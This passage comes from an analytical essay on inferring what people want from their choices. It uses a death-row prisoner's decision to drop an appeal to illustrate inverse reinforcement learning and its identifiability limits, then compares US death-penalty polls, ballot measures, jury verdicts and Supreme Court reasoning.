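| Depressed and choosing badly | −1 | 10 | 0.5 | +4 |

In every row except the last, dropping the appeal is the prisoner's best choice, given what he wants and believes. A depressed prisoner who fits the last row gives up something worth 4 to him by dropping it.

Suppose his lawyer convinces him that the appeal has a good chance. If he dropped it because he thought it was hopeless, he will resume it once he puts the chance above 10%, because $-1 + 10p$ is then positive. If he wants death, a better chance of a life sentence makes the appeal less attractive. If he wants to escape his conditions, he still won't pursue it, since even a near-certain win isn't worth the wait.

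A transfer to better conditions tests that explanation. If the transfer raises $W$ from −10 to −1, appealing becomes worth 4 and he should resume his appeal. A prisoner who wants death won't resume, and neither will one who thinks the appeal is hopeless, as long as waiting remains slightly unpleasant. The state could also offer a life sentence today with no more hearings. Only a prisoner who wants death has a reason to refuse that offer, although a depressed prisoner might refuse it anyway.

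The obvious way to test the role of depression is to treat it. Suppose the treatment works and the prisoner resumes his appeal. He may have wanted to live all along, and depression distorted his choice. Or he may have wanted to die while he was depressed, chosen accordingly, and acquired a wish to live when he recovered. Both accounts can predict that he will refuse any offer while depressed, accept the same offer when well, and say afterwards, "I wasn't myself." No further observation of his behaviour separates them. Yet a court that refused to let him drop the appeal would be carrying out his wishes on the first account and overriding them on the second.

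A false belief can be just as hard to detect. A prisoner might want to live but distrust the legal system so much that he thinks his lawyer's good news is a lie and the offer of a life sentence is a trick. He will refuse whatever a prisoner who wants to die refuses. The tests above therefore only work on someone who believes what others tell him.

The theorem still applies if we ask the prisoner what he wants, because answering is also an action and the policy already includes it. His answer is good evidence if people in his position mostly say what they think. That is a reasonable assumption about many prisoners, but an observer couldn't learn it from behaviour without making another assumption.

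### Supplying the psychology

People judge what others want every day, and they often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones would be enough for a machine to judge what people want.

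One possibility is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, though Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She may want money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two aims are opposites on this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or poor. That works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represents the probability of winning. For a human, the observer would need to know which brain processes represent which things.

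A more common approach is to build particular human failings into the planner. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future exponentially, so each month of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Such a person never changes their ranking of two future events just because both have come closer. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounters, who might divide the value of an event $t$ months away by $1 + t$.

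Suppose a prisoner has to sit through a gruelling psychiatric evaluation, a burden of 6, to get a benefit of 10 one month later. A year ahead, he discounts the burden to 6/13, or 0.46, and the benefit to 10/14, or 0.71, so he plans to go. On the day, the burden is 6 and he discounts the benefit to 5, so he stays in his cell. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both the plan and the refusal with one steady set of wants.

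Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). As Armstrong and Mindermann describe their work, they infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. They also show that an observer who treats every mistake as random noise draws the wrong conclusions when someone repeats the same mistake. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't escape the theorem, because the observer assumes that the prisoner's wants stayed the same between the plan and the refusal. The prisoner would also have refused if he had stopped caring about the benefit that morning.

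Observers can handle ignorance similarly, by considering what a person might believe as well as what they might want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Either he wants anchovies, or he wants tuna and thinks the can contains it. If the observer has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

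Paying attention also takes effort, and a prisoner may drop an appeal because he can't face reading the file. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a test for whether someone's choices are consistent with weighing rewards against the cost of acquiring information. Like Afriat's test, it is a list of inequalities, and solving them gives a set of possible utilities and attention costs that an observer still has to choose among.

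### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so it would be useful to learn them from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, fitting the planner and the reward function in two separate steps. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues concluded the approach faces significant practical challenges.

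Armstrong and Mindermann mention two assumptions that make learning a planner possible in principle. A researcher can start from a noisily rational planner and assume that the real one is close to it, or train on cases where the reward is already known and assume that the same planner applies where the reward is unknown. A game played for money is a plausible training case, since most players want to win. But a researcher who learned from card games how depression affects choices would have to assume that it affects decisions about appeals in the same way. No one could check this assumption, because there is no set of prisoners whose true wishes about execution are known.

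People also learn, so someone who keeps making the same kind of decision should get better at it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer watching a "no-regret" learner, roughly someone who in the long run does about as well as if they had followed the best fixed plan from the start. The observer can work out the learner's preferred action in each situation, but generally nothing about how they rank the others. Applied to an appeal, this would show that a prisoner prefers dropping it to the alternatives he had, but not how he ranks those alternatives. The paper gets stronger guarantees by assuming that the learner is noisily rational, but it acknowledges that this isn't a realistic picture of human limits. To choose with exactly the probabilities this assumes, the learner would need perfect estimates of how good each action is.

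Some evidence suggests that partial corrections to a model of the chooser are worth making. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but making the model less wrong reduced those errors.

### Choices in doubtful cases

Laidlaw and Russell proved in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer, even though it adds beliefs to the things that could explain a choice.

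One of their examples is a decision whether to convict. Let $q$ be the probability of guilt given the evidence. Let $c$ be the cost of convicting an innocent person and $1 - c$ the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting has an expected cost of $c(1 - q)$ and acquitting an expected cost of $(1 - c)q$, so someone who minimises the expected cost convicts when

$$q \ge c.$$

If every defendant is plainly guilty or plainly innocent, everyone reaches the same verdicts, and those verdicts are consistent with any $c$ between 0 and 1. In doubtful cases, people with different values of $c$ can reach different verdicts. Someone who acquits when guilt is 85% likely and convicts when it is 95% likely has a $c$ between 0.85 and 0.95, so they regard a wrongful conviction as about 6 to 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

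Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions an observer needs. To estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error no greater than $\delta$, it is enough to see

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If cases spread evenly over all probabilities of guilt, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. If there are none, no number of decisions is enough.

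The result even covers some people who choose badly. If someone ignores part of the evidence but does the best they can with the rest, an observer who knows what they ignore can still find $c$ about as easily. An observer who doesn't know must see many more decisions, and a technical condition must hold on the ways the person might be choosing. But Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer assumes only that the person's decisions are nearly as good as the best ones, $c$ can remain unknown even after infinitely many decisions.

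None of this conflicts with the theorem, which Laidlaw and Russell cite. They assume that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, which rules out the anti-rational explanation. They also assume that people minimise expected loss, although they note that real people may not, and that the observer knows how the evidence relates to the truth.

That last assumption matters a great deal for the prisoner. Suppose that $W = -1$ and $L = 10$, and that he continues any appeal with more than a 10% chance of success. If an observer could watch him decide about many appeals with different chances, the switch at 10% would reveal that the wait is a tenth as bad as the life sentence is good. But now suppose that he is a pessimist who always believes his chances are half what they are. He will switch at a true chance of 20%, exactly as an accurate prisoner with $W = -2$ would. No sequence of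 appeals separates the pessimist from the prisoner who finds waiting twice as hard. A bet on the outcome might, if the observer assumes that he bets to win. (In any case few prisoners face enough separate appeals for anyone to estimate a threshold.)

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx's main concern is that people care about far more than they ever get a chance to show. He would prefer not to find a scorpion in his bedroom, though he never has. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin has the same preference, although he has no evidence of how the cousin behaves around scorpions. He infers it from other things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

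His proposal is that machines should make the same kind of inference. The value of an outcome $o$ is whatever the person values in it for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus the difference they expect it to make to other things $x_i$ that they value:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Suppose that a prisoner values his daughter's visits at 10. He believes that they would have an 80% chance of continuing if he got a life sentence and would end with his execution, so they add 8 to the value of a life sentence. If he values prison life in itself at −3, the life sentence is worth 5 to him overall, and an observer can predict this before he makes any choice about an appeal. If he then drops the appeal, the observer has a reason to look for a false belief or a bad week before concluding that he wants to die.

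De Font-Reaulx complains that an ordinary utility function leaves out this structure. It can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and values not having the flu, but not that she values the vaccine *because* she doesn't want the flu. Knowing the reason would be useful in the prisoner's case too, since a man who drops his appeal because his daughter has stopped visiting may change his mind if she comes back.

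This works well for extending knowledge of a person's values, but it requires some knowledge of them to begin with. The observer must already know that he values the visits. The observer learned that from something he did or said, by assuming that he mostly acts in his own interests and means what he says. If all of his values and his planning were reversed together, the predictions would not change. De Font-Reaulx treats the theorem's problem as separate, and considers statistical models of how beliefs and values produce actions a preliminary solution to it. He also leaves open what a machine should do about a value that rests on a false belief, such as when someone values smoking because they think it harmless.

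### When the model is slightly wrong

If some assumptions must come from outside, they will be at least slightly wrong. A slightly wrong planner may lead to preferences that are more than slightly wrong.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) compares the standard planners. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no protection against any error in that assumption. If the observer assumes noisy rationality instead, the inferred rewards will still recommend the right actions, provided that the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. Getting $\beta$ wrong does no harm, since it only rescales the rewards. But none of the standard planners gives this guarantee if the observer is wrong about the person's discount rate or about the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate supposed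 at the time that small errors in these would produce similar preferences.

Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an error in the assumed discount rate or outcome probabilities, however small, can leave the inferred rewards at least 0.5 away from the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same way, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated.

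For example, adding 1,000 to the reward for winning an appeal and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for losing leaves the average reward unchanged if the chance of success is 50%. An observer who assumes that figure therefore can't tell the altered rewards from the originals. If the true chance is 49%, the changes lower the average reward for appealing by 20, which is more than enough to reverse the prisoner's apparent preference between appealing and dropping the appeal. With larger changes, an even smaller error would matter as much.

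Small errors in recording behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Under the noisy-choice formula with $\beta = 1$, a prisoner who favours life by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one who favours death by 0.01 chooses life 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can make one look like the other. This might not matter if the prisoner hardly cares, but an observer can't tell how much he cares from the frequencies alone.

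Skalse and Abate prove that large errors are possible in the worst case, not that they are typical, and few researchers would accept a reward function with an unexplained bonus of 1,000 in it. Excluding strange reward functions may restore some of the guarantees, as Skalse and Abate recognise, but the observer then has to be sure that the true one is not among those excluded. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied the same question in 2022 under more favourable assumptions. They assumed that a single reward function fits the data best and, for many of their results, that the fit worsens steeply in every direction away from it. When both assumptions hold, a small error can't move the best fit very far. Skalse and Abate object that many reward functions usually fit real data equally well, and that nobody has shown the steepness condition to be typical.

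Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that this mistake is sometimes catastrophic. It is easy to make about prisoners. An observer who thinks a man turned down a life sentence, when nobody had offered him one, will badly misread his decision to drop an appeal.

More recent theory describes this ambiguity more precisely but doesn't remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even an observer with the right planner, probabilities and discount rate still can't tell from behaviour whether each situation carries a bonus that the person gains on entering it and gives back on leaving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ways to reduce the ambiguity, such as observing people in additional environments. It also warns that a learned reward isn't a measure of anyone's welfare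 unless there is a reason to interpret it as one.

The methods can still be very useful when there are few possible wants and many choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how they trade distance against traffic, hills and scenery. The system improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. An observer can safely assume that nearly all of those travellers wanted to reach their destinations, but can make no equally safe assumption about a prisoner who drops his appeal, because whether he wants to live is what the observer is trying to find out.

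## Surveys of the public, set against its votes and verdicts

A prisoner sentenced to death makes few choices that bear on whether he wants to live, but the American public has left a much longer record of its views on the death penalty. Gallup has asked about it since 1936, and in that time Americans have also voted on it in referendums and sat on thousands of capital juries.

In October 2026, Gallup found that 49% of adults favoured the death penalty for convicted murderers. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first figure below 50% since 1971. But *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that 66% of adults in a Pew Research Center survey in July were in favour, a difference of 17 percentage points.

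### Seventeen points apart

Chance doesn't explain the difference. Gallup interviewed about 1,200 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points according to iefimerida's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. Pew surveyed 3,554, with a margin of 1.9 points. For two independent samples the margins combine as

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 1.9^2} \approx 4.4,$$

so a gap of 17 points is about four times what sampling error would plausibly produce.

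The same arithmetic makes Gallup's headline less dramatic. Gallup's figure for 2025 was 52%, and two polls with margins of error of 4 points have to differ by nearly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Angelus News' *Poll* reports that Gallup itself called the two results statistically similar. The long decline from 80% in 1994 is beyond doubt, but it is less certain that support fell below half in 2026.

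Wording doesn't seem to explain much either. The question in Gallup (2024) is "Are you in favor of the death penalty for a person convicted of murder?" Pew's is "Do you favor or oppose the death penalty for persons convicted of murder?", and its respondents also say whether they feel strongly. Gallup's question mentions only one side, which if anything should encourage people to say yes.

A bigger difference is that Gallup telephones people, while nearly all of Pew's respondents answer online. Pew used to telephone people too, and during the switch it ran telephone and online surveys at about the same time on three occasions. Daniller and Kiley (2021) compared the results in *Death penalty draws more Americans’ support online than in telephone surveys*. The table adds Gallup's nearest telephone poll.

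| Date of Pew's surveys | Pew, online | Pew, telephone | Gallup, telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 65% | 55% | 56% (October 2019) |
| January 2020 | 62% | 53% | none close |
| August 2020 | 65% | 52% | 55% (September–October 2020) |

The two organisations' results were within 3 points of each other when both used the telephone, despite their different questions. Support was 9 to 13 points higher when Pew asked online. The samples were large, with 1,504 to 2,004 people in each telephone survey and 9,895 to 12,638 in each online survey.

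One explanation is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression on the person asking. Someone might tick "favor" on a screen but hesitate to tell a stranger that they want murderers executed. The pattern by party fits this account, because support for executions is probably more awkward to admit among Democrats. In August 2020, 49% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic favoured the death penalty online and 32% did so by telephone, a gap of 17 points. Among Republicans the gap was 9 points. Averaged over the three comparisons, the gap was 8 points among White adults, 17 among Black adults and 18 among Hispanic adults.

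Daniller and Kiley offer this explanation only tentatively, and some of Pew's other results don't fit it well. In January 2020 Pew also asked, in both kinds of survey, whether the death penalty is morally justified for a crime like murder. That seems at least as embarrassing a thing to admit, yet the gap was only 5 points, 66% online against 61% on the telephone. The comparison also wasn't an experiment in which Pew assigned the same pool of people at random to one method or the other. The telephone respondents came from randomly dialled numbers, and the online respondents belonged to a standing panel whose members take surveys regularly. Some of the gap may come from who agrees to take part. (In the 2026 survey, after allowing for everyone who declined to join the panel or left it, the response rate was 3%.)

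Answer options matter as well. Pew's online form has no "don't know" button for this question, and 2% of respondents in 2026 left it blank. The Straits Times' *One in three Americans back second execution attempt after failed one* (2026) describes an online Reuters/Ipsos poll from October 2026 that found 55% in support, 31% opposed and 13% who didn't know or didn't answer. Among people who took a side, 64% were in support, close to the 67% in Pew's survey and well above the 52% in Gallup's telephone poll. The Reuters/Ipsos result looks much closer to Gallup's than to Pew's only when the undecided are counted.

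Even the largest telephone effect Pew measured, 13 points, falls 4 points short of the 2026 gap, though sampling error could account for the rest. The trends are harder to reconcile. Between 2021 and 2026, Pew's online figure rose from 60% to 66%, while Gallup's fell from 54% to 49%. A constant difference between telephone and online answers can't make one series rise and the other fall. Gallup began interviewing on 1 October, the day after Tennessee tried and failed to execute Christa Pike, and that may have reduced support for the death penalty. But Gallup's figure had already fallen to 52% a year earlier. Pew last ran a paired telephone survey in 2020, so the telephone effect may have grown since then.

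Daniller and Kiley note that when social desirability makes people answer differently with and without an interviewer, the answers given without one are typically more accurate. Those answers are probably more accurate about what people think in private, but it is less clear that they are a better guide to what people would stand by. A woman who wants revenge but wishes she didn't might tick "favor" at home and say "oppose" to an interviewer. The second answer could be politeness, or it could express her view of which of her preferences should count.

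### In favour, compared with what?

A preference ranks one thing above another, but Gallup's main question names only the death penalty, so respondents have to supply the alternative themselves. They may be comparing it with life imprisonment, with a sentence that lets a murderer out after 15 years, or with a law that forbids executing any murderer, however terrible the crime.

Since 1985 Gallup has sometimes asked people whether execution or life imprisonment without parole is "the better penalty for murder". The table shows the results, from Prison Legal News' *Majority of Americans Now Favor Life Imprisonment Over Death Penalty*, beside those for Gallup's main question in the same years.

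| Year | In favour of the death penalty | Death penalty better | Life without parole better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 72% and 75% (two polls) | 56% | 34% |
| 2000 | 66% to 67% | 47% | 48% |
| 2014 | 63% | 50% | 45% |
| 2019 | 56% | 36% | 60% |

In each of these years, support was at least 13 points lower when the question offered life without parole as an alternative. In 2019, Gallup asked the two questions in separate polls in the same month. At least 20% of adults, more than a third of the death penalty's supporters, must have favoured it without choosing it as the better penalty. The historian Daniel LaChance, in KJZZ's *Amid talk of public execution, public opinion on death penalty is split* (2026), calls American support "a mile wide and an inch deep", and says support falls further when the alternative includes money for the victim's family.

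These people could consistently prefer life without parole for most murders and still want the death penalty available for a few. When asked about "the better penalty for murder," they may think of an ordinary murder, while anybody who would allow a single execution could say they are "in favor of the death penalty." An observer who took both answers at face value could conclude that many Americans want the courts to have the death penalty but rarely use it.

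Small changes of this kind also affect answers to questions about morality. In May 2026, 52% of Gallup's respondents said that the death penalty was morally acceptable and 39% that it wasn't, according to Bedard (2026), in *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable*. Two months later, 68% of Pew's respondents said that it was morally justified and 28% that it was wrong. Gallup's respondents judged the death penalty as one item in a list of 19 issues that included gambling and birth control. Pew's chose between two statements that both mentioned "a crime like murder". Reading the word "murder" probably makes respondents think about the victim, though the gap between the polls also includes the difference between telephone and online answers.

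Answers to Pew's other questions show that supporters don't all want the death penalty for what it achieves. Only half of them say it deters serious crime, while 90% say it is morally justified. Just 32% say there are adequate safeguards against executing an innocent person. Most supporters therefore favour the death penalty while accepting that it might kill the wrong person.

### Murder in general and murders in particular

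The criminologist Roger Hood ran surveys that asked people for their general view of the death penalty and for the sentence they would give in particular cases. He chose countries where the death penalty was mandatory for murder. Supporters of such a law are committed to the view that death is right for every murder, whatever the circumstances, and Hood could test whether they held that view by describing specific murders.

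In Trinidad, Hood and Florence Seemungal surveyed 1,000 people for *Public Opinion on the Mandatory Death Penalty in Trinidad* (2011). About nine in ten favoured the death penalty for murder, but only 26% wanted it mandatory. When Hood and Seemungal asked that 26% to sentence the offenders in three cases, fewer than half chose death for all of them.

Hood found a larger gap in *The Death Penalty in Malaysia* (2013), based on a survey of 1,535 people. Again 91% were in favour of the death penalty for murder, and this time 56% said that it should be mandatory. But only 14% of those supporters chose death for every murder they judged. They made up

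$$0.56 \times 0.14 \approx 0.08,$$

or about 8% of everyone surveyed. Depending on which answer we use, then, support for Malaysia's law on murder was 56% or 8%. Malaysia made the death penalty discretionary in 2023.

Case descriptions have their own faults. A few sentences can mention that a killer was young or provoked, but they can't convey what a real juror experiences when seeing photographs of the body or hearing from the victim's mother. Whoever writes the descriptions also decides which details to include.

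This affects how much we can infer from a similar survey in Missouri, which the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025) describes. The psychologist Nicholas Scurich told 440 registered voters about the case of Lance Shockley, who had been sentenced to death for murder, and asked whether the governor should grant him clemency. Overall 65% said yes, including 63% of those who somewhat supported the death penalty and 23% of those who strongly supported it. Many mentioned weak evidence or Shockley's good conduct in prison. So they may have doubted his guilt, which is compatible with wanting murderers executed. A different summary of the case could well have produced a different majority. The governor refused clemency, and Missouri executed Shockley in October 2025.

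Japan's government cites public support as a reason for keeping the death penalty, and its surveys find a great deal of it. In 2014, 80.3% of 1,826 respondents agreed that the death penalty is unavoidable, and 9.7% that it should be abolished. "Unavoidable" is an odd choice of word, because a person can call something unavoidable while regretting it. The options in the previous survey, in 2009, were also lopsided. People could say that the death penalty was unavoidable in some cases or that Japan should abolish it in all cases, and 85.6% chose the first, as anyone with doubts but no settled view naturally would.

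The government's survey also has a follow-up question that receives less attention. Of the 80.3%, 40.5% said that Japan might abolish the death penalty in future if circumstances changed, and 57.5% said that it should not. About 46% of the whole sample therefore wanted to keep it indefinitely.

The criminologist Mai Sato has studied how firm this support is. For *The Death Penalty in Japan* (2014), she surveyed more than 20,000 people online and let them choose among degrees of support and opposition, with an undecided option in the middle. Fewer than half said that Japan should definitely keep the death penalty. A year later, in *The Public Opinion Myth*, Sato and Paul Bacon reported a survey that copied the government's methods and found similar overall support. But about seven in ten of those who wanted to keep the death penalty said they would simply accept the government abolishing it.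 They do seem to prefer a country with executions, but only weakly.

### What voters chose

A vote may seem better evidence than a survey, because respondents know that an answer to a pollster changes nothing. In recent votes on the death penalty in California, Nebraska and Oklahoma, the side that favoured it won each time.

| Ballot | What a "yes" or equivalent would do | What happened otherwise | Result |
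|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 34 (2012) | Replace the death penalty with life without parole | Death penalty stays | 48% yes, 52% no |
| California, Proposition 62 (2016) | Replace the death penalty with life without parole | Death penalty stays | 47% yes, 53% no |
| California, Proposition 66 (2016) | Speed up appeals against death sentences | Appeals stay slow | 51% yes, 49% no |
| Nebraska, Referendum 426 (2016) | Cancel the legislature's abolition of 2015 and restore the death penalty | Life imprisonment is the maximum | 61% to restore, 39% against |
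| Oklahoma, State Question 776 (2016) | Write the death penalty into the state constitution | Death penalty stays in ordinary law | 66% yes, 34% no |

The options differ a good deal between surveys and votes. But California's two repeal measures offered nearly the same comparison as Gallup's question about the better penalty, and the results were similar. In 2014, Gallup's respondents chose death over life without parole by 50% to 45%, and two years earlier Californians had voted to keep the death penalty by 52% to 48%. Gallup's main question, on which 63% favoured the death penalty in 2014, would have been a poor guide to the vote. California is more liberal than the country as a whole, so the close match is partly luck. Both repeal measures also included other provisions, such as a requirement that prisoners work and pay restitution to victims' families, and voters had to accept or reject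 the whole package.

Oklahomans could not vote to abolish the death penalty, which was already law and would have remained so if the measure had failed. The 66% who voted yes may have wanted to protect executions from state judges or just to show approval, and some of the 34% who voted no may have supported the death penalty but seen no need to amend the constitution. Nebraskans did choose between having a death penalty and not having one, but the ballot asked whether to "retain" or "repeal" the law that had abolished it, so someone who wanted to keep the death penalty had to vote to repeal. The totals don't show how many voters got this wrong.

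We can also learn little from the totals about how individual voters rank the options. Californians voted on repeal and on faster appeals on the same day in 2016. About 53% voted against repeal and 49% against faster appeals. If the same people voted on both, between 2% and 49% of them voted no twice. Those people voted to keep the existing system, in which the state sentenced people to death but had executed nobody since 2006. They might have liked the death penalty as a symbol, or distrusted ballot measures and voted no on everything.

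Voters differ from the adults whom Gallup and Pew survey because they don't include non-citizens, some people with criminal convictions, or eligible people who choose not to vote. Although a referendum has consequences, a single ballot almost never changes the result, so a voter can express anger about a murder as freely as a survey respondent can.

### What jurors chose

A juror's vote can decide whether a particular person lives. New death sentences fell from 325 in 1986 to about 30 in 2016 and 18 in the pandemic year of 2020, and there were 23 in 2025. The Death Penalty Information Center subtitled its report on 2025 "Majority of Capital Juries in 2025 Rejected Death Sentences". Robin Maher, who directs the Center, told KJZZ that fewer death sentences show that the public is disenchanted with the death penalty.

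Death sentences fell by 93% between 1986 and 2025, while support for the death penalty in Gallup's polls fell from 70% to 52%. Some of the decline in sentences surely reflects a change in public opinion, but it is much too steep to be a direct measure of that change.

Prosecutors decide whether to seek a death sentence, and they may decline because the trial would cost too much or because the defendant will plead guilty in return for his life. In those cases, no verdict shows what jurors would have chosen. The alternative to a death sentence has also changed. Until 2005, jurors in a Texas capital case who rejected death were choosing life with the possibility of parole, and since then they have been choosing life without parole. A juror who most wanted to keep the defendant in prison could have voted for death in 2004 and for life in 2006 without any change in her preferences.

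The voting rule makes a big difference as well. In most states that have the death penalty, all 12 jurors must agree on a death sentence. Suppose that each juror in some terrible case has a 90% chance of favouring death, independently of the others and with no one persuading anyone. The chance that all 12 favour it is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28.$$

If nine in ten jurors wanted a death sentence and each voted independently, about 72% of 12-person juries would fail to agree on it unanimously. Florida has required only eight of 12 votes since 2023, and under that rule the same jurors could return a death sentence more than 99% of the time. Real jurors persuade one another, so the actual difference is smaller, but verdict counts still depend partly on the voting rule.

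### How the Supreme Court infers the public's standards

The US Supreme Court has to judge what punishments the public will accept, because since 1958 it has interpreted the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments by "evolving standards of decency". The Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* explains that the Court has been reluctant to use polls, because their results vary with the polling firm and the wording. It has relied instead on what legislatures, juries, prosecutors and governors do, in effect favoring revealed preferences over stated ones.

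The lead opinion in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) noted that at least 35 states had passed new death penalty laws in the four years since *Furman* struck down the old ones. It also called the jury "a significant and reliable objective index of contemporary values". By March 1976, courts had sentenced more than 460 people to death under the new laws. Juries chose death in only a minority of cases, but the lead opinion suggested that this might reflect a humane wish to keep executions for the most extreme crimes.

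That interpretation is reasonable, and Pew's and Gallup's figures give it some support. But if frequent death sentences show that the public accepts the punishment, and rare ones show that the public wants it kept for the worst cases, it is hard to see what number of verdicts would count as evidence against public support for the death penalty.

The Court has since used the method to rule out executions for certain groups. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), it barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Eighteen states with the death penalty exempted this group, and 16 of those states had adopted the exemption since 1989. The majority put particular weight on how consistently states had moved in that direction. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Court barred the execution of people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. Again, 18 states with the death penalty exempted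 the group, and another 12 had no death penalty, so the majority counted 30 of the 50 states on the side of exemption.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Roper*, counted 18 states that barred executing juveniles out of the 38 with the death penalty. He thought that states without the death penalty had expressed no view on who should be exempt from it, and compared consulting them to polling the Amish about electric cars. The majority replied, in substance, that a state which executes nobody has decided against executing juveniles. The dispute is about which options legislators had in mind, and the statutes don't settle it. A legislature that abolished the death penalty because of wrongful convictions might have been willing to execute a 17-year-old whose guilt was certain.

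Polls have played only a small part in these cases. The majority in *Atkins* cited some in a footnote to support a conclusion it had already drawn from statutes. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected even to that, because the Court knew little about how the pollsters had chosen their samples or worded their questions. His caution seems fair, given the 10-point gap between Pew's own telephone and online surveys. But statutes are also an imperfect record of opinion, because a law stays in force until a legislature repeals it. Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, said after the failed execution of Christa Pike that "the people of Tennessee make that decision", although strictly speaking the state's legislators made it many years ago.

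The justices also don't treat the count as final. In both *Atkins* and *Roper* they said they must apply their own judgment as well, so the public's standards, however measured, are one of two factors in the decision.

The Court's capital rulings of 2025 mostly concerned other issues. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma* it ordered a new trial because prosecutors had let false testimony stand, and *Gutierrez v. Saenz* was about a prisoner's right to sue for DNA testing. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 the Court allowed a state to schedule a second execution date for a prisoner who had survived the first attempt. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of adults thought that the government should try again, 39% preferred life in prison and 26% weren't sure. Since 55% of the same respondents supported the death penalty, some of its supporters evidently did not favor a second attempt.

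### The jurors who may not serve

If juries are an index of the community's values, it matters who can sit on one. Before a capital trial, in a process called death qualification, lawyers and the judge question potential jurors about the death penalty and remove those whose opposition is too strong.

Until 1968, many states removed potential jurors who expressed any doubts about the death penalty. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois*, the prosecution had removed nearly half of the potential jurors this way. The Supreme Court overturned the death sentence, saying that the state had produced a jury "uncommonly willing to condemn a man to die". Justice Potter Stewart's opinion cited a 1966 poll in which more Americans opposed the death penalty than supported it, so a jury without opponents could hardly speak for the community. Gallup's figures for that year are 42% in favour and 47% against, the only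 time in its series that opponents have outnumbered supporters.

After *Witherspoon*, judges could still remove people who would never vote for death, and in 1985 the Court widened the test to cover anyone whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" their performance as a juror. A year later, in *Lockhart v. McCree*, Ardia McCree argued, with support from several studies, that death-qualified juries were also more likely to convict. The majority criticised the studies but ruled against him even assuming they were right. In the majority's view, people who can't apply the law aren't a distinct group with a right to representation on a jury, and a jury is impartial if each of its members will follow the law.

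This rule spoils jury verdicts as a measure of public opinion, because it removes people for holding one of the opinions the verdicts are supposed to measure. It may still be a good rule for running trials, since a state with a lawful penalty needs jurors who are able to consider it. Defence lawyers can likewise remove anyone who would vote for death automatically.

Pew's 2026 figures give a rough idea of the effect. If judges removed the 13% of adults who strongly oppose the death penalty and nobody else, support among those left would rise from 66% to

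$$\frac{66}{100 - 13} \approx 76\%.$$

Removing opponents of the death penalty tends to exclude a larger share of the Black people in the jury pool than of the White people, because 70% of White adults favour the death penalty, compared with 49% of Black adults. Excluding opponents biases juries towards death sentences, while the requirement of unanimity makes those sentences rarer than jurors' individual views would suggest, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel out.

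### Where answers and choices conflict

In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced he was commuting the sentences of all 548 people on the state's death row to life without parole, according to iefimerida. It is hard to say whether he was going against what Californians want.

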